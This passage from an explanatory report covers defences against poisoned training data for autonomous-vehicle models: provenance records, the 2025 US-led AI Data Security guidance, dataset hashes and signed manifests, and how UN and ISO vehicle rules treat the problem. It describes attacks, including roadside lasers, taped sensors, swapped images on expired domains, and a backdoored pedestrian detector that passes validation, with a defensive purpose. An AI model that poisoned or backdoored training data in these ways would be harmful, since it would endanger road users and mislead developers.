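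The objection is correct, but the record is still useful once somebody has found one false clip, because it shows which car the clip came from. In the earlier example of screening a million clips, all 1,000 false clips came from one car that had recorded 5,000. A clip from that car therefore had a 1 in 5 chance of being false, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a clip chosen at random from the full million. Checking all the car's clips at two minutes each would take 167 hours, compared with about 3,400 hours for every clip the screening software had flagged. It would also find the false clips that the software had missed, as long as the reviewer could recognise them.

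This depends on the false clips having something in common. Clips affected by a roadside laser would share a place and time rather than a sensor, so the record should include the car's position. Clips affected by tape on a sensor's cover would fall between two inspections, which the record can include like any other event. If a technician finds tape on Friday and the sensor was clean on Monday, the recordings in between are suspect even though all their signatures are valid.

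A provenance record helps only if someone finds a first false clip, so it can't replace screening. It's most useful when a developer also has an independent way to discover that a sensor has been producing false data, such as a firmware audit.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting training data, with partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed, append-only database that records where data came from and how they changed. The organisation should sign the original data, and anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. If somebody crops or alters an example and stores the result, it should become a new entry with the changes documented.

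The most useful instruction for a driving company may be to verify the database's certificate before training, each time the training system accesses the data. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

The agencies also explain why dataset publishers should provide hashes. Some large image datasets consist of links to pictures on other people's websites. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures hosted there, and the agencies estimate that an effective attack can cost as little as $60. Users can detect a replacement by checking the downloaded picture against a published hash. Driving datasets are less exposed to this attack because they usually distribute the recordings themselves.

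Some of the advice fits driving less well. The agencies recommend signing a dataset when an organisation takes it in, but by then a recording may have passed through a sensor, a network and a recorder. They also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance usually indicate drift (conditions have changed since training), while sudden changes are more likely to indicate an attack. That is a poor test for a backdoor, which may leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. The agencies are more careful about provenance, quoting a warning that signed information about a file's origin does not by itself show whether the content is "true".

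None of this is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that government agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance.

### What datasets and companies publish

Public driving datasets provide part of a provenance record. KITTI's website has a dated list of corrections and additions, and Waymo numbers the releases of its Open Dataset and describes the changes. Researchers can use this information to identify the version they used, but not to find out which firmware a sensor was running or who changed a label.

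Many recording files contain checksums. Waymo distributes many of its scenes in the TFRecord format, which stores a short checksum with each record, and MCAP, a recording format popular in robotics, can store one for each chunk. These checksums don't protect against deliberate changes. None of the major public driving datasets seems to come with a signed manifest, a list of every file and its hash with the publisher's signature. Creating one would take few resources, because a dataset of a million files needs about 32 megabytes of hashes and one signature.

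Autonomous vehicle companies disclose very little about their private data archives. They may keep good internal records, since debugging requires knowing which data trained which model, but there is little public evidence that they sign recordings in the car or that outsiders can check the records. Tools for signing datasets exist. *Sentry*, for example, builds on Sigstore, a signing service already used for open-source software.

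### What the regulations and standards require

UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers only where governments apply them. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied in the EU to new types of ordinary cars and goods vehicles since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. It has applied to new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind these regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

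| Document | Legal force | Sensors and software | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where governments apply it | Manufacturers must assess and manage cyber risks, including manipulated sensor data | Not mentioned |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where governments apply it | Manufacturers must document, check and protect software updates | No listed requirement |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | A process for finding and managing cyber risks in vehicles and parts | Company servers are outside its scope |
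| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Safety of AI components in vehicles | A process for specifying, building, checking and maintaining datasets |

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system before it can get a vehicle type approved. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must manage risks from suppliers, report to the authority at least once a year and assess every threat on a standard list. The list, in *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), includes compromised parts from suppliers, the replacement of authorised sensors and the manipulation of data collected by a sensor, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor.

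The corresponding remedies are general. For physical manipulation of sensors, the regulation calls for measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which won't stop a laser aimed at a sensor from the roadside. Elsewhere, it suggests that comparing data from different sources could reveal manipulated sensor data. If a listed remedy is not enough, the manufacturer must find another, but it is largely free to choose which.

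The wording is also weaker for messages inside the car. A vehicle "shall verify" the authenticity and integrity of messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment, while measures to detect malicious internal messages only "should be considered". LiDAR packets seem to count as internal, so a manufacturer could probably get approval without authenticating them if it convinced the authority that it had handled the risk another way.

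Regulation 155 also requires enough forensic data to analyse attempted or successful attacks. It doesn't specifically require raw point clouds or signatures, or set a retention period. Its threat list covers dishonest staff and intruders on company servers, but mainly where these could lead to an attack on a vehicle or a data breach. Poisoned training data could still count as one of the "other relevant" risks a manufacturer must consider. Prototype cars that only collect data may never need type approval, so the rules may not apply to the vehicles whose recordings matter most for training.

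*UN Regulation No 156*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), covers software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it has passed verification and validation. The manufacturer must also protect the identification numbers that link a car's software to its approvals. The regulation calls values that reveal changes to software "integrity validation data", which can include checksums and hashes, according to Glama's copy of *UN Regulation No. 156*.

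These records could help find the cars that run an affected model, which is the last step in responding to an incident. But they don't connect the model to its training data, so a manufacturer could retrain its pedestrian detector on poisoned recordings, test it, document the update correctly and deliver it with a valid hash.

**ISO/SAE 21434** is the engineering standard that manufacturers commonly use to meet Regulation 155. It sets out how to identify threats, judge risks and divide responsibilities with suppliers, but it does not prescribe particular technologies. VCA points to Clause 7, which covers agreements between manufacturers and suppliers. A carmaker could use such an agreement to require a LiDAR company to provide signed firmware, attestation or access for auditors. The standard covers production vehicles and their parts, but not prototypes or company servers.

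**ISO/PAS 8800**, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024, comes closest to covering training data. ISO can issue a PAS more quickly than a full international standard. The specification concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles and treats a dataset as having its own requirements, safety analysis, testing and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues based their dataset safety framework on it. The specification mainly addresses unsafe behaviour caused by errors and by shortcomings in the AI system, such as too few examples of pedestrians at night. A developer could build a provenance record into this process, which would probably make the dataset's safety easier to justify.

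Newer UN rules for automated driving may add some requirements for stored data. The rules, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, include audited safety management and data storage in the vehicle, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives governments six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

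The new rules also leave manufacturers considerable freedom. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN forum has prepared parallel global rules that the United States could use. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), has asked for public comments on the draft and on how it might relate to future American rules.

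A separate UN working group's draft reference document of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names data poisoning as a risk in managing data for automotive AI. The draft gives examples of ways to reduce each risk it identifies, but manufacturers don't have to follow them. When the forum set up the group in 2025, the EU's representative insisted that the group's work should not prejudge whether governments later write binding requirements.
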